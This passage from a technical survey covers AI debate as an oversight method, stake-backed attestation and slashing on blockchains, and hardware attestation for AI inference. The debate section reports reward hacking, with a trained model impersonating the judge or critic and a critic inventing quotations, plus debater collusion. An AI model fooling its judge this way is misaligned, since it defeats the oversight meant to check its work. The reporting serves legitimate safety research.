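Writing out every step of a long argument takes a lot of work. The 2018 version of debate avoids this by letting Alice state a few large claims and expand only the one that Bob challenges. But Bob has to know which claim to challenge. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit this requirement, a difficulty known as the obfuscated arguments problem. The problem had arisen spontaneously in experiments.

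Suppose N is a 600-digit product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that N is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors. Alice claims that N is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to locate a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for a number this large. If he guesses, he will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

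In this example Bob could show the judge the quick test, but most questions have no such test. The judge also cannot take Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any long argument, even a correct one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Alice the job of finding the error. She still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only has to estimate the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way. For the 1,000 ranges, Bob can estimate 99.9 per cent for each. Nobody who cannot factor N can do better, so Alice cannot reliably find an estimate to attack. If neither side can locate the flaw, Bob now wins. The paper proves that he can find suitable estimates with computing effort comparable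 to Alice's.

The drawback is that some correct arguments also fail. If N is prime, all of Alice's 1,000 claims are true, but Bob can still give each a probability of 99.9 per cent. Each estimate is wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for Alice to prove to a judge with imprecise opinions. Yet together the estimates allow for a factor in one of the ranges, which leaves her conclusion in doubt.

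An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. If she has one and can settle the smaller claims herself, she can beat any dishonest Bob. Here she could use the quick test instead of the 1,000 ranges. The soundness guarantee does not depend on stability, because an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice no matter how she divides her claim. But for some questions every practical argument may be unstable, and the protocol then rejects true answers along with false ones.

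An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

### Experiments with judges

The theorems assume that debaters play well and that the judge can settle the final point, and only experiments can test those assumptions. In 2022, short debates about a story did not help people answer questions on it. In 2023 and 2024, debate did help when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not, which suggests that much of the benefit came from quoting evidence the judge lacked. A 2024 study of AI judges weaker than the debaters found small or inconsistent gains when both had the same information.

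In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, both before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Judges in a comparison group instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements.

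People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate, and fell slightly with a single adviser, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Results for AI judges that had been given no particular belief varied widely:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
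| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Gemini and Claude could be due to chance. The human percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. That is a real improvement, but with so few people the final score is not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

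*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a smaller gain for people judging claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points with debate and fell by 1.3 points with a single adviser. In that study, AI judges imitating people of various backgrounds were correct 78.5 per cent of the time after debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the people themselves. So people are not always better judges than AI models.

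*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why debate helps some AI judges and not others. A stronger model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. In three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic in those pairs was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. This may explain why debate didn't help, but only five pairs were tested, so the explanation is tentative. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

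Debate was originally proposed as a training method, and during training the debaters can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model judged its answer correct (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its accuracy was falling while its rewards rose.

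When trained alongside a critic, the model reached a peak accuracy of 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic, and then held steady. When trained on the correct answers, it reached 77.3 per cent. The stability may matter more than the two extra points, because developers without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. In another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, debate training also raised accuracy, but the critic's exploitation of the judge grew worse. Both experiments used mathematics, where researchers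 can measure accuracy against known answers. Nobody has yet shown the same benefit on questions without known answers, where debate is most needed.

### When both provers are wrong

If two provers return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the customer accepts it. If they return different wrong answers, bisection exposes at least one of them, and the referee accepts the remaining answer, which is also wrong. Bisection shows that the loser made a mistake, but the winner's answer is guaranteed to be correct only if at least one prover is honest.

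Adding provers makes that assumption safer if they fail independently. If each of the 17 full nodes had an even chance of being dishonest, the chance that all of them were dishonest would be 1 in 131,072. But nodes that run the same faulty software or run in the same data centre can all fail together, in which case using 17 is no safer than using one.

AI debaters are especially likely to share faults, because in most experiments they are copies of one model. Rewarding only the winner discourages deliberate collusion, and Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that it can also overcome bad instructions. When they told both debaters to mislead a weakened judge, training still raised the solutions' accuracy to about its usual peak, because correct solutions were the easier way to win. They consider this a mild test, because an instruction is easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

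A shared false belief is harder to deal with because it can survive without collusion. In doubly-efficient debate, once training is over, users trust Alice's answer as long as Bob does not object. If Bob shares her false belief, he will not object, and users will trust the false answer.

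## Attestation backed by stake

A verifier can also accept a statement because the people who signed it stand to lose money if it is false. On ledgers that use proof of stake, parties called validators deposit coins and then vote on the ledger's state by signing messages. If someone shows that a validator broke the voting rules, the ledger takes some or all of its deposit, a penalty known as slashing. Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin, wrote in an early summary of the idea that "security comes from putting up economic value-at-loss" (quoted in Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024, *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*).

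The main advantage of attestation backed by stake is that the person relying on the statement has little work to do. A phone can check a signature in milliseconds, however long the computation behind it took. The validators have to run the computation, but they don't have to generate a proof of it, which could take many times as long. They can also sign statements that no proof system covers, such as who won an election. The deposit gives each signer a reason to be honest, whereas refereed delegation assumes that one of the provers is honest.

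### How a light client relies on a quorum

Ethereum's validators run each block's transactions and vote for blocks whose headers contain the correct state root, with votes weighted by stake. A block becomes final after two rounds of voting in which validators with two thirds of the stake agree, and full nodes will no longer replace it. To check a balance, a light client needs a header with enough signatures, along with a Merkle branch from the header's state root to the account.

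The signatures are only as informative as the checks the signers made. On ledgers like those that Tas and colleagues study, validators don't run the transactions, so a block could contain a false root even if every signer were honest.

In August 2026 Ethereum had 901,505 validators with about 42.3 million ETH, its currency, at stake. Light clients check only a sample of validators' signatures, because they could not check that many when Ethereum introduced its current method in 2021. About every 27 hours, the ledger draws a sync committee of 512 validators at random, and a client accepts a header if two thirds of them have signed it. The state root also commits to the next committee, so the client can use a Merkle branch to identify whose signatures to check next. Ethereum's *Sync Protocol* describes the design as suitable for phone wallets and for bridges, which are programs on one ledger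 that act on events on another.

The random draw works well if most validators are honest. Even if half were dishonest, fewer than one draw in ten trillion would produce the 342 dishonest members needed to approve a false header. But the stake adds almost no security. Lion (2026) points out in *EIP-8390* that committee members lose nothing if they sign a header for a nonexistent chain, so anyone who bribed them after the draw would not have to compensate them for lost deposits. Kissling (2024) proposed a penalty in *EIP-7657*, warning that a dishonest committee might also take control of later committees, but the proposal has stalled.

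Lion thinks a penalty would not be enough. With average deposits, 512 validators have about 24,000 ETH at stake, compared with about 14 million ETH for a third of all validators. He proposes abolishing the committee and giving light clients a succinct proof that validators holding two thirds of the total stake voted for a block. One GPU can now produce such a proof in the 6.4 minutes between rounds of voting, and checking it takes milliseconds. The proof shows only that the votes exist, so the client still relies on the stake as its reason to believe the root. The proposal is a draft, and before Ethereum could adopt it, someone would have to run a public service that supplies the proofs.

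### Why two quorums must overlap

Suppose validators have staked 300 coins in total, and two conflicting roots for the same block each have signatures from validators with 200 coins. Together the two groups have 400 coins, 100 more than exist, so validators with at least 100 coins must have signed both roots. In general, two quorums of at least two thirds overlap in at least

2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3

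of the stake. An honest validator never signs two conflicting roots. The two signatures are therefore proof of guilt, which anyone can check without running a single transaction.

Researchers call this property accountable safety. As *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) defines it, if a ledger ever finalises conflicting blocks, a cryptographic proof must identify at least f dishonest validators and, except with negligible probability, no honest ones. Each Ethereum vote links an earlier block to a later one, so the rules also forbid a validator from casting a vote that spans another of its own. Otherwise, validators could support a conflicting history without voting twice in the same round.

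The penalty depends on how many validators offend together. Under rules that Ethereum adopted in 2022, a validator that offended alone lost 1/32 of its stake, or 1 ETH out of 32. eth2book's *Slashing* gives the formula for a second penalty as

min(B, 3XB/T),

where B is the validator's stake, X is the stake of all validators slashed within 18 days before or after it, and T is the total stake. If a tenth of the stake offends together, a validator with 32 ETH loses about 9 more. If a third does, it loses everything.

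Slashing also makes bribery more expensive, because a validator that takes a bribe to double-sign loses its deposit if the attack fails, when it would otherwise lose nothing. *STAKESURE* (2024) therefore estimates the cost of corrupting a third of the validators from the value of their stake. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) puts Ethereum's total stake at roughly $100 billion, so a third would be about $33 billion.

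The overlap argument applies only to conflicting signatures. If two thirds of the validators signed one false root and nothing else, there would be no second signature to use as evidence against them. Full nodes would run the transactions and reject the root, but a light client would accept it. All the offences that eth2book lists involve validators contradicting themselves, so signing a single false statement is not one of them.

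### Claims that stand unless someone objects

Optimistic schemes penalise a single false statement. One party posts a claim with a deposit, and the claim stands unless someone posts a conflicting claim and deposit before a deadline. Arbitrum, a rollup on Ethereum, resolves such conflicts with a protocol called BoLD. The two sides bisect their disagreement, a program on Ethereum acts as referee, and the losing side forfeits its deposit. As in refereed delegation, one honest party is enough for the correct claim to win, as long as Ethereum works correctly and eventually processes that party's messages.

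The deadline has to allow for time when an attacker blocks honest messages. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) assumes that this might total about a week, while the moves themselves take several hours. Arbitrum's original protocol therefore gave each side a little over a week on a clock that ran only when that side had to move.

Deposits did not prevent deliberate delays in that protocol. An attacker could back a false claim from one account and the true claim from several others. Those accounts would challenge the false claim one at a time and lose on purpose, as slowly as possible, before an honest party got its turn. With ten accounts, the attacker could delay the result by about 20 weeks by giving up ten deposits. Because of this risk, Arbitrum allowed only a small group of well-known parties to take part.

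In BoLD, a claim commits to every intermediate state as well as the final one, so a true claim allows only one answer to each bisection question. An attacker's accomplice can no longer make a true claim lose by defending it badly, because anyone can take over its defence. The honest side needs only one deposit for its claim, and the dispute ends within a fixed time however many accounts the attacker has.

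### When cheating loses money

A deposit deters cheating only if the expected loss is greater than the expected gain. Let G be the gain if nobody catches the cheat, S the stake the cheat loses if someone does, and q the probability of that happening. The expected profit from cheating is

(1 − q)G − qS,

which is negative exactly when

q > G/(G + S).

If G is $100 million and S is $1 million, q must be above 100/101, or just over 99 per cent. Doubling the stake lowers the threshold only to 98 per cent. A stake of $100 million would lower it to 50 per cent, and a stake of $1 billion to about 9 per cent.

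G has to include everything the cheater could take before losing the deposit. Suppose an operator with a $1 million deposit serves 1,000 customers and could take $10,000 from each of them at once. It could take $10 million in total, which is ten times its deposit, even though the deposit is 100 times what it could take from any one customer.

The formula also assumes that an operator caught cheating keeps none of the gain. That is reasonable for a rollup, where nobody can withdraw money based on a claim until the challenge period ends. It may be wrong for an AI reply that a customer acts on immediately. If the operator keeps G even if caught, its expected profit is G − qS, and the threshold rises to G/S. With a gain of $100 million and a stake of $1 million, even certain detection would not deter the operator.

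### Whether anyone checks

q depends on people who have to pay for their checks. Suppose a check costs $1 and catching a cheat pays $1,000. If operators never cheat, every check loses $1, so people stop checking. Operators can then cheat without risk. Economists call this an inspection game, and blockchain researchers call it the verifier's dilemma.

The game has no equilibrium in which each side always does the same thing. In the equilibrium it does have, operators sometimes cheat and checkers sometimes check. If operators cheat with probability p, a check earns 1,000p dollars on average, so it breaks even at

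p = 1/1,000 = 0.1 per cent.

If operators cheated less often, nobody would check, and if they cheated more often, everybody would.

A larger operator stake leaves this rate unchanged, because it does not affect whether a check pays for itself. It does reduce how much checking is needed to keep the operator at break-even, so in equilibrium people check less. *opML* (2024), which applies optimistic disputes to AI models, gives the cheating rate as C/(R + L), where C is the cost of a check, R is the reward for catching a cheat, and L is what the checker loses if a cheat succeeds. If the checker in the example would also lose $1,000 from a successful cheat, the rate falls to 0.05 per cent.

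A cheating rate of 0.1 per cent might be tolerable for AI replies, but on a rollup one false claim could let someone steal every coin. At that rate, a rollup that posted a claim every hour would have a 50 per cent chance of at least one attempt to cheat within 29 days.

Adding checkers doesn't necessarily help, since each may leave the work to the others. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, calculate that the probability of failure is lowest with the smallest feasible number of validators. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, finds the same problem in a more detailed model and shows that challengers need deposits too, because those with little to lose would rather challenge claims at random than check which are false.

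In practice, the severity of the dilemma depends largely on L. An exchange that would lose $10 million to a false claim has good reason to spend $1 checking it, and a rollup needs only one such party. Ethereum does not pay a separate reward for finding double signatures, because whoever proposes the next block could copy the report and claim the money. Volunteers have still reported offences quickly, according to eth2book. But comparing signatures takes much less work than rerunning transactions or an AI model, so the same may not hold for those tasks.

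### Planted errors and compulsory checks

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, designed Truebit, a market for computation, with the dilemma in mind. They blame the dilemma for a temporary disruption of the whole Bitcoin network in July 2015. They argue that paying people to check does not solve the problem because they can collect the fee without checking, and that paying them for the errors they find works only if they expect to find some.

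Truebit therefore occasionally instructs and pays the party doing a computation to submit a wrong answer. If one task in 1,000 has a planted error, a prize of more than $1,000 for finding it makes a check that costs $1 worthwhile, even if nobody ever cheats. Checkers can't tell which tasks have planted errors, so they have to examine them all, and they will also find any genuine cheating.

The prizes create a new reason to cheat, because someone who learned which errors were planted could collect the money without checking anything. The party told to submit a wrong answer could tip off a friend, or claim the prize itself under another name. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of these errors Truebit's "Achilles' heel" and devote much of the design to protecting against it.

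Other designs make checking compulsory. Mamageishvili and Felten would require validators to post their own results with some probability. If that probability is high enough, their best strategy is to do the computation every time. In Zhang and Wang (2024), *Proof of Sampling*, the protocol selects a random share p of AI requests, and the customer sends each of these to a second server as well. If the two replies differ, the network's nodes vote on which server was dishonest, and a two-thirds majority decides. Everyone's only rational strategy is to be honest if

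p > C/((1 − r)(R + S)),

where C is the cost of computing a reply, R is the payment for it, S is the stake, and r is the share of servers that a cheat controls. If a reply costs $1 to compute and pays $1.20, the stake is $100 and r is 10 per cent, checking about 1.1 per cent of requests is enough.

That figure is for a server that cheats only to avoid the cost of computing. If a false reply also brings in an outside gain G, Zhang and Wang's general condition becomes

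p > (C + G)/((1 − r)(R + S + G)).

If the server is judging the outcome of a bet and would win $1,000 by lying, the right-hand side is slightly above 1. Even checking every request would then not deter the server, because the second server would be an accomplice one time in ten.

### EigenAI

*EigenAI* describes a service in which an operator runs a deterministic AI model on a specified type of GPU, signs hashes of the request and the reply, and publishes both in encrypted form. For a limited time, anyone can request an audit, in which a few nodes repeat the run and which carries no penalties, or file a full challenge. A committee drawn in proportion to stake then handles the full challenge by decrypting the request inside secure chips, rerunning the model and voting. The reply stands if at least two thirds of the votes confirm that it matches the rerun's output byte for byte. Otherwise the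 operator loses its stake, and the challenger and the committee share part of it.

One honest rerun is enough to detect a false reply, but punishing the operator depends on the committee's vote. A dishonest two thirds of the committee could uphold the false reply. Slightly more than one third could get an honest operator slashed, because a reply fails if it gets less than two-thirds support. The design assumes that at least two thirds of the stake is honest. If that assumption fails, the last resort is for stakeholders to agree among themselves on a corrected ledger.

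*EigenAI* is inconsistent about how much checking is enough. Its formula for the operator's expected profit leads to the threshold G/(G + S), but the caption to its payoff diagram gives G/S, which would be right only if operators kept the gain after being caught. The difference is small when the stake is much larger than the gain.

The published tests measure repeatability and speed, but not how often anyone would challenge a reply. Every output matched across 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs, but outputs from the older A100 GPU never matched those from an H100. Faulty memory caused some early mismatches until the team turned on error correction. In a live service, a fault of that kind could make an honest operator lose its stake.

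### Punishing an attacker in time

A penalty also fails if the attacker has sold its stake before anyone can collect it. Budish and colleagues studied when a ledger can punish an attacker who makes it finalise conflicting histories, without also harming honest participants. The answer depends on the network and on how much stake the attacker has:

| Messages arrive | Honest validators | Attacker's share | Can a ledger guarantee targeted punishment? |
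|---|---|---|---|
| Within a known time | May go offline | One half or more | No |
| After delays of unknown length | Always online | One third or more | No |
| Within a known time | Always online | Less than two thirds | Yes, with a suitable protocol |

In the first case, an honest group and a dishonest group hold equal stakes. The dishonest group cuts off contact and builds its own history in secret. The honest group has to continue without it, since the missing validators might be offline. When the dishonest group publishes its history, a newcomer cannot tell which group was hiding. Any rule that punished the dishonest group here would punish the honest group if the roles were reversed.

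The second case can arise when three groups of validators hold equal stakes and one group is dishonest. If a network failure separates the two honest groups, the dishonest group can vote with both. Each honest group then sees a two-thirds majority and finalises its own history. The dishonest validators have signed both histories, but nobody can compare the signatures until the network recovers, and by then those validators may have sold their stakes.

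In the third case, honest validators can obtain the evidence in time and agree on a new state without the attacker's stake. Budish and colleagues achieve this by adding a third round of voting to an existing two-round protocol. They assume that validators stay online and that people can reach one another within some known period, perhaps days or weeks, by means outside the network if necessary. Such delays help explain why Ethereum makes validators wait a long time to withdraw their stakes. Its penalties for inactivity encourage them to stay online.

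Larger coalitions may be able to block penalties, because a penalty takes effect only when validators include it in a block. Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that if the validators willing to join an attack are numerous enough to control which transactions the ledger includes, joining can be an equilibrium in which they risk none of their stake. This holds for any positive gain from the attack, so increasing the amount staked does not necessarily make a ledger more secure.

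The theorem describes an idealised attack that requires a larger coalition than is needed just to create conflicting histories. The theorem does not account for any fall in the value of the attackers' coins, or for social slashing, in which people outside the protocol agree to continue with a version of the ledger that excludes the attackers' stake. Chung and Liu-Zhang think social slashing may be the only effective remedy after such an attack.

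### Faults that leave evidence

Slashing is fair only if the evidence would convince someone who was not there. Two conflicting signatures from the same validator meet this standard. So does a wrong result from a deterministic program, as long as the data needed to rerun it is available. A validator's failure to vote does not meet it, because the validator may be attacking the ledger or may have lost its internet connection. This is one reason Budish and colleagues confine their analysis to conflicting histories.

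Many of the things people pay for leave no conclusive evidence of whether they meet the agreed requirements. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems and standards for AI agents that hire and pay one another. Seven gave only a limited guarantee, which needed further assumptions, against accepting work that failed to meet the agreed requirements. The other five gave no guarantee. For example, a payment program may release the money as designed when an appointed evaluator approves the work, even though the approval is weak evidence that the work is good.

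If a system required evaluators to deposit a stake and penalised those who disagreed with the majority, an evaluator who correctly reported a flaw that the others had missed would lose money.

### The record of slashings

Ethereum has slashed very few validators since it introduced staking in December 2020. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counts 248 cases up to 15 May 2023, 230 for conflicting votes and 18 for conflicting blocks. About 81 per cent were detected within ten slots, or two minutes. By February 2024 the total was 414 out of about 1,174,000 validators that had ever made a deposit, according to Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking*. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* puts the total at 525 in September 2025.

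Nearly all of these cases seem to have been accidents. With one exception, eth2book attributes them to operators who ran the same validator's keys on two machines, perhaps to have a backup. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) reports that 39 validators were slashed in one day because the staking company Ankr mistakenly started a second copy of them during maintenance.

These figures show that Ethereum detects double-signing quickly, but they are weak evidence that stake deters attacks. The record would look the same if nobody had wanted to attack, or if organising a third of the validators had been too difficult. Solana, another large ledger, has relied on social slashing, and Helius, a Solana services company, reports that no validator there has ever been slashed.

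The exception on Ethereum was deliberate. In April 2023, a validator exploited a flaw in the software that passes blocks from builders to validators and took about $20 million from automated traders, according to Flashbots' *Post mortem*. Sproul observes in *Unbundling attacks on MEV relays using RPC* that double-signing is rational whenever the profit exceeds the penalty, which was usually about 1 ETH. That was then worth less than $2,000, or about one ten-thousandth of what the validator took.

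## Attestation by hardware

A party with money at stake can still sign a false statement if the profit exceeds the penalty. Hardware attestation is meant to remove that choice. The signing key is stored inside a chip, where the machine's owner cannot read it, and the chip uses the key only to sign a description of the software it has loaded. A customer who trusts the chip's maker can then check an AI reply by verifying signatures.

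The main advantage of hardware attestation is speed. FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time as an ordinary run, while a well-configured GPU with attestation often loses only a few per cent of its throughput. Nobody has to recompute anything, so the model can run with ordinary floating-point arithmetic and random sampling. Attestation also avoids the main obstacle to replay, because the customer doesn't need the weights.

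Hardware attestation is already sold as part of confidential computing, which runs programs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the hardware encrypts so the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the AI company Cohere has added confidential computing to an existing service to keep customers' data out of reach of both Cohere and the cloud provider. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell, SpaceXAI and the speech company Deepgram among its users. According to Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, builders that use trusted computing now produce nearly half of Ethereum's blocks.

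Companies sell these products mostly for secrecy, and few customers can use them to check which model answered. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google's and Amazon's main services for calling AI models do not offer attested replies, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document this option. It estimates that providers could meet a legal requirement for attestation within two to three years because the hardware is already in production.

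### How a chip reports its software

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the IETF published as guidance rather than a formal standard. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares the evidence with a policy, and the relying party acts on the verdict. When an AI company's server sends a customer a reply, the server is the attester and the customer is the relying party. The verifier can be a program on the customer's laptop or a service that someone else runs.

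The procedure has five steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a private signing key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. It records the hash before running the bootloader.
3. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can do the same for an application.
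4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the recorded hashes.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the hashes with reference values for approved software.

Many systems keep the hashes as one running value R. Before each new component starts, they compute

new R = Hash(old R, Hash(component)).

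Software can add to R but cannot restore an earlier value. If an operator alters the kernel, the bootloader records the altered kernel's hash before that kernel gains control. Changing the bootloader to record a false hash does not hide the alteration, because the read-only code has already recorded the changed bootloader's hash.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing old signed evidence. Without it, the operator could start the approved software once, save the evidence, switch to other software, and send the saved evidence to every customer.

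Attesting an AI server requires evidence from two kinds of chip. As Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the program runs in a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, which sets up an encrypted link to the GPU. The GPU can start work only after it passes attestation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes an NVIDIA service that checks the evidence from both chips. Once the check succeeds, the model's owner can release the key that decrypts the weights, and so run a secret model on somebody else's machine.

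Machines that nobody has tampered with sometimes fail these checks. Some NVIDIA GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working, but the repair changes their measurements. An NVIDIA advisory warns that older drivers may reject the repaired GPUs.

### Which model gave the reply

The signature covers the weights only if the system has measured them too. If the approved software runs whatever model it finds on the disk, the company could swap in a cheaper model and every hash of the software would still match.

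*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that closes this gap by hashing the weights once at start-up. The hardware signs the hash along with the verifier's random number, and the verifier compares the hash with the expected value, which is c for the AI company's claim. A second signed statement ties the model's hash to the input, the fixed system prompt and the output, so it also covers the hidden instructions.

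Ordinary attestation covers the software on a device but not what the device then computes, as *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out. Without the second statement, a company could forward the customer's challenge to an honest server and generate the reply on a different server.

In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) prevent this by giving the approved program its own signing key, which never leaves the protected environment. The initial evidence ties the key to the program and to a hash of the deployment's description. The program then uses the key to sign each input and output, together with hashes of its state before and after.

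Those last two hashes matter for a ledger. An operator could shut down an approved ledger program and restart it from yesterday's saved balances. The software would pass every check, but a customer would receive an old balance. Du and colleagues therefore require a separate mechanism to establish which earlier state the program must continue from.

The same technique can link a model's reply to a test result. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a protected environment runs a safety benchmark and signs a statement linking the model's hash to its score. A later attestation links that model and score to a user's prompt and the reply. Neither attestation establishes how well the score measures the model's safety.

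### The overhead on current GPUs

Confidential computing hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. It mainly causes delays when the CPU sends work to the GPU and when GPUs exchange data, because the hardware has to encrypt that traffic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that sending one piece of work to a B200 GPU took 15.7 microseconds with confidential computing and 3.45 without it.

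In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters required about 185 such submissions for each step of generating text. These added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, and output fell by a third. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling the submissions. In a synthetic test, bundling reduced the time per step from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times.

Tests on other GPUs show a similar dependence on software and workload. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured two models on the older H100, while NVIDIA tested its newer B300:

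| GPU | Workload | Loss of output | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15% and 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| B200 | 8 billion, unmodified software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | 72 billion, modified software | usually about 1% or less | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | 229 billion, long replies | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | 397 billion | 1–7.5% | NVIDIA |

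(Wang and colleagues give their losses as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide by the lower output.) The lowest figures come from NVIDIA and from Asad and Grunseid, who work for a vendor. These figures also depend on the traffic, and on the eight B200s the loss rose to about 14 per cent when replies were only 256 tokens long. Training on eight GPUs took 11 to 13 per cent longer in two tests, and 24 per cent longer in a third that used 8-bit arithmetic.

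*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) argues that running entire inference or fine-tuning jobs in trusted hardware is impractical for large models because memory is limited and performance is slow. The B200 and B300 results make this claim hard to defend for models that fit on one server. Confidential mode reserved only 0.7 of a B200's 183 gigabytes of memory. The claim may still apply to jobs that span many servers, since confidential mode blocks the fastest way of moving data between GPUs in different machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure that case.

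### What the makers exclude

Nertney and Mandakolathur list software attacks, replayed messages and "basic physical attacks" among the threats that NVIDIA's design covers. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Excluding denial of service is unavoidable, because whoever runs the machine can always disconnect it.

Vendors and critics disagree about whether attestation should withstand physical attacks. SecurityWeek reports that researchers published physical attacks in 2025 that undermined attestation on current Intel and AMD platforms, and also NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because it relies on those platforms. Intel (*TEE.fail*, 2025) and AMD (security bulletin, 2025) both reply that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD plans no mitigations. Schneier disagrees in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model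 secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

How much the exclusion matters depends on whom the customer suspects. A business worried about a cloud provider's remote administrators can still benefit from the hardware if it trusts the people with access to the building. A customer who suspects an AI company of substituting a cheaper model is worse off if the servers are in the company's own data centre, because the company then has physical access to them.

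Birkholz and colleagues describe one remedy: a verifier can accept only the keys of particular machines, such as those kept in a secure place, instead of the keys of every chip a manufacturer has certified. An AI company could put its servers in an independent data centre and publish their keys. Its customers would then have to trust the data centre's staff.

### Attestation first, proof later

Some designs use attestation for an immediate answer and a slower method to catch hardware failures. In *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a customer provisionally accepts a reply once its hardware signature passes verification. A random draw then selects some batches of replies, and the provider must produce a zero-knowledge proof for one reply in each selected batch. In the other batches, anyone who reruns the model and gets a different reply can start a dispute before a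 deadline. The two sides settle the dispute by bisection, and a provider caught cheating loses its stake.

Chan and colleagues suggest a selection rate of about 1 per cent. With 100 replies in a batch, the provider would have to prove only one reply in 10,000, which would take little extra GPU time even at FlashProve's overhead. Proofs this rare would almost always miss a single altered reply, so the design relies on disputes to catch it.

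Those disputes may be difficult to start. The customer encrypts the question so that only the protected program can read it, and the public record contains only its hash. An outsider therefore could not rerun the model unless the customer shared the question. The signed data also contain no separate hash of the weights, so the approved program itself must reject the wrong ones. Chan and colleagues' performance figures come from simulations, so the design remains untested in a real service.

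Even if the fallback works, a customer who acts on a reply immediately relies entirely on the hardware. A customer who waits until the deadline has passed will accept a false reply only if the hardware failed and neither a random proof nor an honest challenger exposed it.

Du and colleagues offer providers a way to postpone the proof without trusted hardware. The provider commits to the data that a proof would need, puts the commitment in the customer's receipt, and generates the proof only when an auditor requests it. In a test with eight calls to a model, postponing the proofs reduced the protocol's delay during service from 1.2 seconds to about 9 milliseconds. The proofs covered only part of the computation, so the test did not measure how long a full audit would take.

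### Trusting a chip maker

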